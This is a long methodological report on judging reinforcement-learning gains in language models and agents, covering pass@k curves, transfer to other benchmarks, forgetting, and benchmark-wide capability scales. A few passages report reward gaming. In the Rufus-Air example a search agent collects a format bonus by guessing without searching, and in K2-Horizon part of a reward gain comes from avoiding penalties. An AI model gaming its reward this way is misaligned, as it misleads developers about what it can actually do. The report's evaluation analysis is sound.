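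The crossings are real for some models, but the losses are small. With 128 attempts per problem, ProRL-1.5B failed on 33 problems that its starting model had solved, and solved 11 that the starting model had not. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. In many of the failures, it kept returning the same wrong answer. RL helped with most hard problems and made a few almost impossible, rather than causing a general loss of ability.

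Yang also trained one small mathematics model in several ways and allowed up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest of 3,000 new problems. The four RL versions fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind it. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions ended 24 problems ahead of the starting model. One RL version had led by 23 points on single attempts, so its final deficit of about half a point was small by comparison.

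### Longer training and tasks the model never solved

Yue and colleagues' runs may have been too short or too narrow for RL to teach anything new. In the 2025 ProRL (prolonged RL) paper, Liu and colleagues argued that training longer on more kinds of tasks extends what a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the gains appeared on tasks where the starting model did poorly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. Yang tested the ProRL model on competition mathematics, where its starting model already got 60% right on the first attempt. The two results are compatible, because long training can help a model solve unfamiliar tasks and still make it lose a few solutions to familiar ones.

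*RL Grokking Recipe* also introduces a family of puzzles intended to require a new strategy. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. After RL in several stages on 742 similar puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts imply an average success rate below about 0.02% before RL, though success may still have been possible. With an increase from that rate to 100%, RL added an ability in any practical sense.

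This seems to conflict with the earlier point that a model learns nothing from pass/fail RL on a task if every attempt fails, but the training stages help explain it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues more generally that before RL can work on the hardest problems, a developer has to supply some other structure, such as easier problems that lead up to them.

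A model can also gain a new skill by combining old ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers than in training and expressions with structures they had not practiced. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, RL mainly taught a model which of two ways of reasoning it had learned from fine-tuning to use for each problem. Together with Qu's string experiments, these results suggest that RL can combine and improve skills a model already has, but seldom creates the component skills.

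### Larger models and agents

Results from 2026 extend the comparison to larger models and to agents, though few are as thorough as Yang's. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states without qualification that RL does not expand ability. In its main example, RL raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Both pass@64 scores are consistent with a test of 30 problems. On such a test, the model would have gone from solving 20 problems to solving 19, a difference far too small to support the conclusion.

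Cursor, by contrast, reports in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* that the average result and the best of several attempts both rose throughout RL for its production coding model, on held-out coding tasks and on its own benchmark. This is evidence against a trade-off between the two in agentic coding, but it comes from the model's developer. A rising best result over a few attempts also doesn't show what the starting model could have done with hundreds.

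*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on multi-turn tasks, including a grid-navigation game, programming and Terminal-Bench. The RL-trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, across three RL algorithms and several model families. These findings fit a possible reason Yue and colleagues had given for their own negative result, which was the lack of multi-turn interaction.

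Developers can collect this evidence with little extra work, because RL already samples many attempts per task. The K2 Team tracks pass@k over the 32 attempts at each training task. A rising reward isn't enough evidence on its own. *K2-Horizon* reports that the specialist model for office work improved from 58.9% to 80.2% on the training reward, which subtracts penalties, but only from 69.3% to 80.3% without them. About half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties rather than solving more tasks.

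### Varying the number of tool-use rounds

Pass@k treats an agent's whole attempt as one unit, although an agent may fail because it ran out of steps. Zhai and colleagues therefore introduced pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of tool use. For example, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director, but which doesn't know who directed the film, has to search for the film before it can search for the director. With T = 1, it can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets. With T = 0, the measure becomes ordinary pass@k without tools.

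Zhai and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. They trained another copy by supervised fine-tuning on one worked example for each of the same questions. They then tested each model on 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question. Each attempt allowed up to five rounds of search, except on the mathematics problems, which allowed no tools and which neither copy had trained on. The table counts the questions each model solved at least once.

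| | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude from the last row that RL expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps. The comparison with the starting model is too small to establish this. After RL, the model gained five questions and lost one. If RL had no real effect, each of those six changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 14/64, or about 0.22. The comparison with fine-tuning is stronger. The RL-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL-trained model never solved. The same calculation gives a probability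 of 22/1,024, or about 0.02. But the study makes several comparisons, so this one deserves less weight than it would alone.

Across both kinds of search question, the RL model had ten gains and two losses against the starting model. A split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.04 if gains and losses were equally likely. This modestly supports a benefit from RL on search tasks in general, but not one specific to dependent steps. The study's confidence intervals are not enough to decide this because they cover only the randomness of the attempts, not the choice of 100 questions. The result also depends on when training stopped. The RL model solved 78 of the two-step questions at step 850 and 81 at step 1,000, so stopping at step 850 would have left a lead of one question.

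Other details make the result hard to interpret. The starting model solved 67 of the two-step questions with a single search, so those questions didn't strictly require two. On single attempts at the two-step questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the starting model, 33.5% against 36.3%, and it took the lead only at around four attempts. Zhai and colleagues define new ability as solving a problem that the starting model can't solve with any number of attempts. Testing 64 attempts can't show this, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

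The fine-tuned model may have done poorly because of the particular examples it was trained on. Zhai and colleagues built them from a template, and the fine-tuned model tried an average of 15 different search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL model. In Yang's experiment, fine-tuning on worked solutions did better than RL at large k. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve.

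The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so it wasn't a base model in the sense used here. The experiment therefore measures what RL added to an already post-trained model, not how much of the starting ability came from pretraining. The same is true of Yue and colleagues' programming experiments and the four pairs in Yang's main test. Starting from a true base model is also a problem, because it may fail for trivial reasons. One that Yang tested failed to finish 78% of its answers, and its RL-trained version stayed far ahead at every k.

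### Why reliability matters more for agents

A small gain in reliability can make an agent usable for long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 100th power.

| Success per step | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

The two agents differ by less than a point on a test of single steps, but by more than 50 points on the 100-step task. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Real agents often notice a failed command and try again, but one early misunderstanding can also make all the later steps fail.

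The same arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. On the 1,000-step task, the 99% agent has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, while the 99.9% agent is almost certain to. An evaluator who scored only whole tasks would conclude that RL had added an ability, even if it had just made each step more reliable. Zhai and colleagues saw something similar on the five two-step questions that only their RL model solved. The starting model usually found the right first paragraph but failed to use it for the second search. They attribute the gain to RL favoring the more successful of the model's existing strategies.

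Success within 64 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes, but someone who asks an agent to send an email or move money needs the first attempt to be right. A gain in reliability alone can therefore make a model much more useful, even if the model can't solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

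### Reading the curves

The table sets out what each pattern supports when an evaluator compares a model before and after RL on the same tasks.

| RL-trained model compared with the model before RL | What the curves support | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead at k = 1, level at large k | RL made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do | Whether both scores are near 100%, which would hide a difference |
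| Ahead at k = 1, behind at large k | RL added reliability but cost the model some solutions | Whether the loss is larger than chance, and whether guesses count as successes |
| Ahead at every k, with a lasting gap | RL added ability, or made very rare successes common | Whether the earlier model failed because of formatting or a token limit, and whether the gap survives more attempts |
| Level or behind at k = 1, ahead at large k | RL widened the range of tasks the model sometimes solves, without making it more reliable | Whether the lead rests on a handful of tasks |
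| Behind at every k | RL made the model worse at these tasks | Whether a tight token limit caused the loss, as it did in one of Yang's programming tests |

Outsiders can draw the same curves for two released models, but a gap that persists over more attempts may come from a better base model as well as from RL. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench hardly shrank when each model had four attempts, so Sol's lower score was not just bad luck on the first attempt. But four attempts are too few to show that Sol can't do the tasks it still failed.

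## Test whether gains carry over to different tasks

A model that solves more of a benchmark's tasks, or solves them more reliably, may have improved only at tasks of that kind. To check, an evaluator can test it on tasks that differ from its training tasks in content, format, tools or length. Improvement on these tasks, called transfer, is the most direct evidence that targeted training also raised general model quality.

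Developers usually begin with an in-distribution holdout, a set of tasks kept out of training but drawn from the same environment and graded the same way. A higher score on these tasks shows that the model did more than memorize the training tasks, but it can't show transfer, because only the individual tasks differ. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that a model can earn rewards by exploiting the tool formats, the grader or the task templates, all of which the holdout shares with the training set.

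In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon describe training a search agent with an early version of the reward that included a bonus for giving a final answer in the required format. The model learned to exploit the bonus by guessing without searching. A holdout graded with the same bonus would have counted those guesses as progress.

### What to change

The tests below are ordered from most to least similar to the training tasks. The examples assume a model trained to add features and fix bugs in code repositories.

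| What differs from training | Example | What a gain makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The source of the tasks, with the format unchanged | Repository tasks written by another organization | The model learned quirks of one collection or its grader |
| The harness | Other tools, prompts and control loop | The model learned to operate one set of tools |
| The length | A complete system that takes hours to build | The skill breaks down as the work gets longer |
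| The domain | Spreadsheets or customer service | The model learned only about software |
| The kind of ability | Factual questions, writing or mathematics, without tools | The gain is limited to agentic work, or other abilities paid for it |

Most public benchmarks change several of these conditions at once, so if the score doesn't rise, the evaluator can't tell which change kept the gain from carrying over. Varying one condition alone takes little extra work because the tasks and the grader already exist. For instance, the evaluator can rerun the holdout in a second harness or with renamed tools.

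### Other coding tasks

The Surge AI study, in which Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks, covers the first three rows of that table. Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks produces broad gains. The study's design limits how much that interest could affect the result. The researchers decided in advance to use the final checkpoint, did not tune any training settings on a benchmark, and reported all six benchmarks they ran. They also checked that no training task overlapped with a benchmark task.

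| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL | Gain (95% interval) | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | Like training |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | Like training |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | New |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | Like training |
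| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | Like training |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | New |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so the evidence for a gain depends on combining the benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted the two as one. The average gain across the five independent benchmarks was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newer versions of Terminal-Bench came out after the team had collected its training tasks. If training had no effect, a difference this large on those benchmarks alone would occur about 4 times in 1,000. This is good evidence that the model improved on new coding tasks as well as on Surge AI's own.

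The evidence on new harnesses is weaker. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mehta and colleagues took the untrained model's score from an outside evaluator, Artificial Analysis, instead of running the model themselves, so a difference in setup could account for some of the 14.6-point gain. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5% in their own run, compared with a published 31.0%. Using their own score would have raised the gain to 16.9 points. An outside baseline can therefore change a gain by several points, though it does not always inflate it.

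SWE-Marathon is the other test with a new harness and the only one with much longer tasks. Its tasks require building complete systems, with time limits of up to 10 hours. The trained model solved 5 of the 20 tasks and the untrained model solved 1, so the claim about long tasks depends on a difference of four tasks.

*ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside Surge AI, tests whether gains carry over to a new harness. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with RL in a harness called Kilo Code and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in another, Terminus 2. Its average score over three runs rose from 41.6% to 50.6%, a gain of about 8 of the 89 tasks. Three rival training methods reached only 43.8% to 46.1%. On SkillsBench, which tests specialist workflows, the same four methods gained 15 to 22 points. All four therefore improved much less on the benchmark with the new harness,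 although the two benchmarks also differ in content and difficulty.

Every benchmark in the Kimi study tests coding or command-line work. Terminal-Bench 3 includes problems from science, security and media, but the model still solves them by typing commands, and a program grades the result. The study therefore provides little evidence about general quality, because the trained model could have become better or worse at writing, answering questions or solving mathematics problems without affecting any of the six scores.

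### From office work to software

The August study by Mehta and colleagues tested tasks that were less similar to its training tasks. Surge AI's task authors wrote realistic office tasks in 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsing, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use, and a program checks the finished files against several criteria. The researchers used 363 tasks for training and held out 40.

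Their starting model, Qwen3.5-122B, rarely solved one of these tasks even in four attempts, so pass/fail rewards would have provided little training signal for RL. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then ran RL with partial credit for one pass through the same 363 tasks.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
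| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

SWE-Bench Pro provides the best evidence of transfer. Its tasks come from a domain absent from training, and with 731 of them, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points if the two models' results are independent. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to two or three tasks and could easily be chance. If training had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, all five outside scores would rise about one time in 32. But the benchmarks overlap in what they test, so Mehta and colleagues decline to calculate a combined significance level.

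Toolathlon, where scores rose most, was the least independent of the five. It inspired the training collection, which reuses some of its tool servers and tool descriptions. The researchers also looked at its leaderboard when they chose the starting model and the model to imitate. They kept its tasks and graders out of training, so the gain doesn't come from leaked answers, but familiarity with the tools may explain some of it.

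The BFCL-V4 average combines gains in some categories with small losses in others. In an earlier breakdown of the results, the agentic score rose by 5.1 points, multi-turn by 5.0 and Live by 2.6, while Non-Live and Hallucination fell slightly. Mehta and colleagues give no figures for the two falls.

They also ran the full training only once and did not test the model between fine-tuning and RL. The SWE-Bench Pro gain could therefore have come from imitating Kimi K2.6's attempts at office tasks, in which Kimi may have used working habits from software tasks. If so, the gain did carry over to a different task, but it isn't evidence about agentic RL.

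Office training raised Qwen's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 5.8 points, from 20.5%. Training on 1,700 coding tasks, most of them in that benchmark's own format, raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score by 4.7 points, from 60.1%. This doesn't show that office tasks are better training for software work, because Qwen started much lower, and a weaker model may have more failures that are easy to fix.

An earlier Surge AI study is easier to interpret because it has no separate fine-tuning stage. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated the customer support desk of a computer-parts retailer and used RL to train GLM 4.6 on 1,000 tasks. The model's score rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-out tasks, from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon (averaged over three runs), and from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Its scores on two parts of BFCL rose by 2.0 and 4.5 points.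 All of these tests involve tool use. The study gives no results for τ²-Bench's other domains. Retail is the domain most like the training tasks, so the average gain on customer service tasks may be smaller.

According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), transfer to new environments depends on how rich the training environment's observations are and how much planning its tasks require. Adding small amounts of irrelevant content to the observations made models more robust in other domains, perhaps because they had to learn to pick out the relevant information. The Surge AI results come from detailed environments with varied tasks, so they are weak evidence about transfer from narrower environments.

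### Abilities outside agentic work

When training on some tasks lowers a model's scores on others, researchers call it forgetting. To detect it, an evaluator needs the model's scores on tests that don't involve tools, from both before and after the agentic training.

Chang and colleagues did this for part of Rufus-Air, a series of eight post-training stages applied to an open base model with 106 billion parameters. The general agent stage trained the model on about 2,000 tasks in synthetic tool environments. It raised the retail part of τ²-Bench from 74.0% to 83.8% and MCP-Atlas, another tool-use test, from 35.0% to 42.8%. The coding agent stage followed. Scores on the non-agentic tests hardly fell at either stage:

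| Test | Before agent training | After general agent stage | After coding agent stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 87.1 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 94.7 | 96.2 | 95.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 71.2 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.4 | 76.4 | Not reported |

The small rises are weak evidence of transfer. Before agent training, the same checkpoint scored 73.4 on GPQA in one evaluation and 71.1 in another, so repeated measurement alone can move this score by more than 2 points. The coding agent stage is also a weak test of forgetting, because it was short and raised SWE-bench Verified by only 2.2 points and Terminal-Bench 2.1 by only 1.4 points. Training that improves its target tasks so little may not change much else. The final model's SWE-bench score was the same as before the coding agent stage.

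Creative writing is the possible exception. After all three agent stages, the model won 38.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test, while the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model won 60.3%. A final stage, which trained the model toward responses that a reward model preferred, raised its win rate to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues report no writing score from before the agent stages, so it is unclear whether agent training damaged the model's writing or the writing was already weak.

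An experiment with a smaller model separates the effects of imitation and RL. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and then tested it on mathematics and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Imitating expert actions lowered its GPQA score from 51.5% to 44.6% and left its mathematics score about the same. Further training of the imitation-trained model with ordinary RL brought both scores close to the original model's. Since household tasks can't have retaught the model science, imitation had probably disrupted its reasoning without erasing its knowledge, and RL repaired the reasoning.

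The same study also tested a new kind of RL, in which the model chooses between an expert's action and one of its own. This version scored highest on both tests, but its 53.4% on GPQA beat the original model by less than four of the 198 questions. It was a weaker agent, solving 62% of familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94% after imitation and ordinary RL. Liu and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for their best agent, which combined all three kinds of training, so the results don't show one model leading at both reasoning and agent tasks.

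Studies of other kinds of training also find that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict how an agent's environment would respond. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, one model lost 10.1 points after fine-tuning and 2.4 after RL, while another lost less than a point with either method. Mehta and colleagues cite two comparisons that also favor RL. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that RL generalized to new rules and visual variants, while fine-tuning led models to memorize. Huan and colleagues (2026) found that RL on mathematics transferred to other domains better than fine-tuning on the same problems.

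A likely reason is that RL adjusts the probabilities of text the model already produces, while fine-tuning pushes it toward text from another source. The difference matters for released agents because developers normally use both. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen base model on several agentic datasets. Most of them raised reasoning scores, but every one lowered scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and CSQA. Even the reasoning gains may not be transfer, because a base model has had no training in answering questions and almost any fine-tuning can help it with the format.

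Some RL runs have raised non-agentic scores slightly. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-billion-parameter model to write web applications. Its scores rose from 18.7 to 20.5 on a test of factual reliability, from 49.2 to 51.4 on long-context reasoning, and from 82.1 to 82.4 on mathematics. The model writes each application in a single response, so this is not agentic RL in the sense used here. The comparison also starts from the fine-tuned model, so it leaves out any forgetting during fine-tuning. On the target benchmark, the average score rose by 14 points, but the score for one type of application, tools, fell from 31.6% to 24.1%.

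Together with the unchanged mathematics score in Zhai and colleagues' search experiment, these results suggest that moderate agentic RL usually changes reasoning scores little. They don't show that it makes a model much better at reasoning in general. Forgetting could be worse in commercial training than in the office-work and Kimi studies, which trained only a small add-on to the weights. Earlier research cited by Mehta and colleagues found that this method causes less forgetting than training all the weights.

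Training longer on the same tasks can also hurt performance. In the office-work study, a second and third pass over the 363 tasks brought no improvement and eventually made the model worse, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting. When Liu and colleagues doubled the RL stage without adding new tasks, the score on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, fell from 30.5 to 20.1, and the WebShop score fell from 39.5% to 33.4%.

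A rising average can also hide tasks that a model could once solve and no longer can. Li and colleagues measured this kind of loss in mathematical reasoning and reported forgetting scores between 6.4% and 56.1%. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) looked for it in a search agent by saving the agent's weights every 5 steps over 500 steps of RL and comparing which questions each of the 100 versions solved. Luck can look like forgetting in this comparison. If every version had a 5% chance of solving a question, at least one would almost certainly solve it, but the last version would probably fail. The study reduces this problem by counting only questions that several versions solved.

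### Working habits or knowledge

The Surge AI researchers believe that the trained models mainly carry over a way of finishing work. The models read the requirements more carefully, test what the task requires, protect what already works, and check the result before they stop. On this account, they had most of the necessary knowledge before training.

The untrained Kimi model's failures on DeepSWE support this. Of its 83 failed attempts, 59% passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested behavior, and 84% broke nothing that worked before. In one task with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them in the right place and passed every test.

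Other cases involve subjects absent from training, such as compression. When the trained model was asked to write a decompressor with no reference program to compare it with, it first wrote a compressor. It could then compress some data, decompress it and check that the original came back. Its training tasks had given it a specification and a hidden grader, so they rewarded it for checking its own work.

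It is easy to read too much into these examples because Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model passed. In such pairs, the trained model will nearly always look more careful. Reading the tasks that only the untrained model solved would show whether the trained model also picked up bad habits.

The office-work study has broader evidence because it compares the two models' behavior on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, the average number of added lines fell from 416 to 112, and the model reread less of what it had already seen. These are large changes in working style after training that contained no software engineering. But testing rose by 36 points and the score by only 6, so on most tasks the extra testing did not turn a failure into a success.

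Persistence may explain some of the gains too. During RL, an attempt that met fewer than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using a variety of tools and ending normally. In an earlier evaluation, the score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, perhaps partly because the model now produced a file for the grader to check. The researchers did not train a version without this reward. The reward can't explain all the gains, since it gave no credit for running tests or meeting a requirement precisely.

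The results across tests also fit the idea of working habits. On BFCL, the largest gains were in the multi-turn and agentic parts, where planning and checking matter most. Mehta and colleagues found that after the customer-support training, the number of Toolathlon tasks solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, while the number solved at least once rose only from 32 to 38, so most of the improvement was in reliability. By contrast, scores on knowledge tests rose slightly or fell after agentic training.

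Working habits are a plausible explanation for much of the transfer between agentic tasks, though no experiment has isolated them as the cause. An evaluator could test this by telling the old model to list every requirement, test each one and check the final result. If these instructions close much of the gap without training, the old model was missing a habit. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on targeted skills, an optimized prompt recovered less than half of the gain from training. The evaluator could also sort the tasks by how close the old model came to finishing them. Better habits should help most on tasks it nearly finished and much less on tasks it didn't know how to begin.

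If the explanation is right, the gain extends beyond the training domain, because careful checking helps with any job that has clear requirements and a way to test the result. Checking helps less when the model lacks a fact or when quality is a matter of taste.

### Rules for a fair test

A developer who wants a transfer result to be convincing should settle most of the design before training begins.

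- **Use tasks released after the training data was complete.** This prevents the developer from choosing or writing training tasks to match them. It doesn't remove overlap in the tools, so the developer should also say which tools, formats and graders the two sets share.
- **Fix the checkpoint in advance, or choose it on separate tasks.** Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will then be about 3 points too high on average. In Rufus-Air's contest-programming stage, the team carried forward the checkpoint at which its LiveCodeBench score peaked, so that score probably overstates the gain a little.
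- **Report every benchmark and every part of it.** The list should exist before the results do. A reader can't interpret five gains without knowing whether the developer ran five tests or fifteen, and an average can hide losses like those on BFCL.
- **Run both models under the same conditions.** The two DeepSWE baselines show why.
- **Test after each training stage.** Without a measurement between fine-tuning and RL, nobody can say which one produced the transfer or the forgetting.
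- **Include tests that could reveal a loss.** Facts, writing and mathematics should be among them, with scores from before the agentic training. Small tests can miss real damage. If both models score around 75% and their results are independent, a 3-point drop equals two standard errors only on a test of about 1,670 questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198.
- **Repeat the training.** More benchmark tasks reduce the error in measuring one trained model, but only further training runs show whether the recipe would produce the same transfer again.

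## Separate general from specialised gains across many benchmarks

Transfer experiments require a model's weights from before and after the training. Outsiders seldom have both, but they do have many published scores. They can use a new model's results on many benchmarks to estimate how much it improved overall, calculate how much that improvement should have raised its headline score, and treat any excess as a sign of specialization. The method takes few resources, and Epoch AI already publishes most of the data. However, the estimate of overall improvement also relies on benchmarks that developers may have trained for.

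### One scale for models and benchmarks

A plain average of scores won't do, because nobody has run every model on every benchmark, and 60% on an easy test means less than 60% on a hard one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. They assume that each model has a single capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

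predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

The slope, α, determines how fast the score rises with capability. It is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow when they range from easy to very hard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

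A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores matter less than one might expect, because two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks.

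The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this equation, with the scale fixed so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch's new method for calculating the index, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch publishes the average with a 90% interval.

### A score above the prediction

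Suppose an old model has a capability of 155 and scores 50% on a benchmark of terminal work whose difficulty is also 155. Its successor scores 77% and was also tested on three benchmarks that don't involve tools. All numbers in this example are invented, and the difficulties and slopes are assumed to be known.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | New model's score | Predicted at capability 160 | Predicted at capability 163.4 |
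|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 140 | 0.10 | 88% | 88% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 150 | 0.08 | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| Long documents | 145 | 0.12 | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Terminal work | 155 | 0.10 | 77% | 62% | 70% |

The three scores without tools all fit a capability of 160. At that level, the equation predicts a score of σ(0.10 × 5), or 62%, on terminal work. The general improvement would therefore bring 12 points of the 27-point rise, and the other 15 are extra. On terminal work alone, the new model performs like one with a capability of 167.

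This calculation leaves the terminal score out of the general estimate. Including all four scores raises the best fit to 163.4 and the prediction for terminal work to 70%. The excess then shrinks from 15 points to 7, which makes part of the specialized gain look general. A single score has less influence when a model has twenty of them, but the ECI includes models with as few as four usable scores. An analyst should therefore remove the headline benchmark and closely related benchmarks before estimating general capability.

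A better-suited harness, leaked tasks or a larger token budget could also produce the same excess as targeted training, so the checks on test conditions have to come first. The old model's score also has to be compared with its prediction, because if it too was 15 points higher, the new model's excess would already have been present in the old one.

Ho and colleagues found such deviations in real data. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimized more for code and Google DeepMind more for multimodal tasks. The evidence does seem weak, since the equation left nearly 30% of the variation unexplained on the average benchmark with more than 25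 scores, and a single deviation could easily be part of that unexplained variation.

### How much the benchmarks have in common

A single score can summarise a model's performance only if most benchmarks rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI tested this using rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for pairs in different categories (0.68).

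Some of these correlations rest on only five shared models. Two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more on five models about 12% of the time. The wide range of release dates is a bigger problem. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put such models in much the same order. The same tests might disagree about two models released in the same month, which is often the comparison people want to make. Epoch acknowledges that a wide range of release dates tends to raise the correlations.

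Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. When Burnham did this for Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it does well on nearly every benchmark.

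The second component barely exceeded what random data of the same shape would produce. Its weights are positive for agentic tests, including The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative for two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Models therefore score high on it when they are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

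Burnham had to estimate missing scores from those of the five most similar models. These estimates follow patterns already in the data, so they may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are, or obscured a smaller specialised ability.

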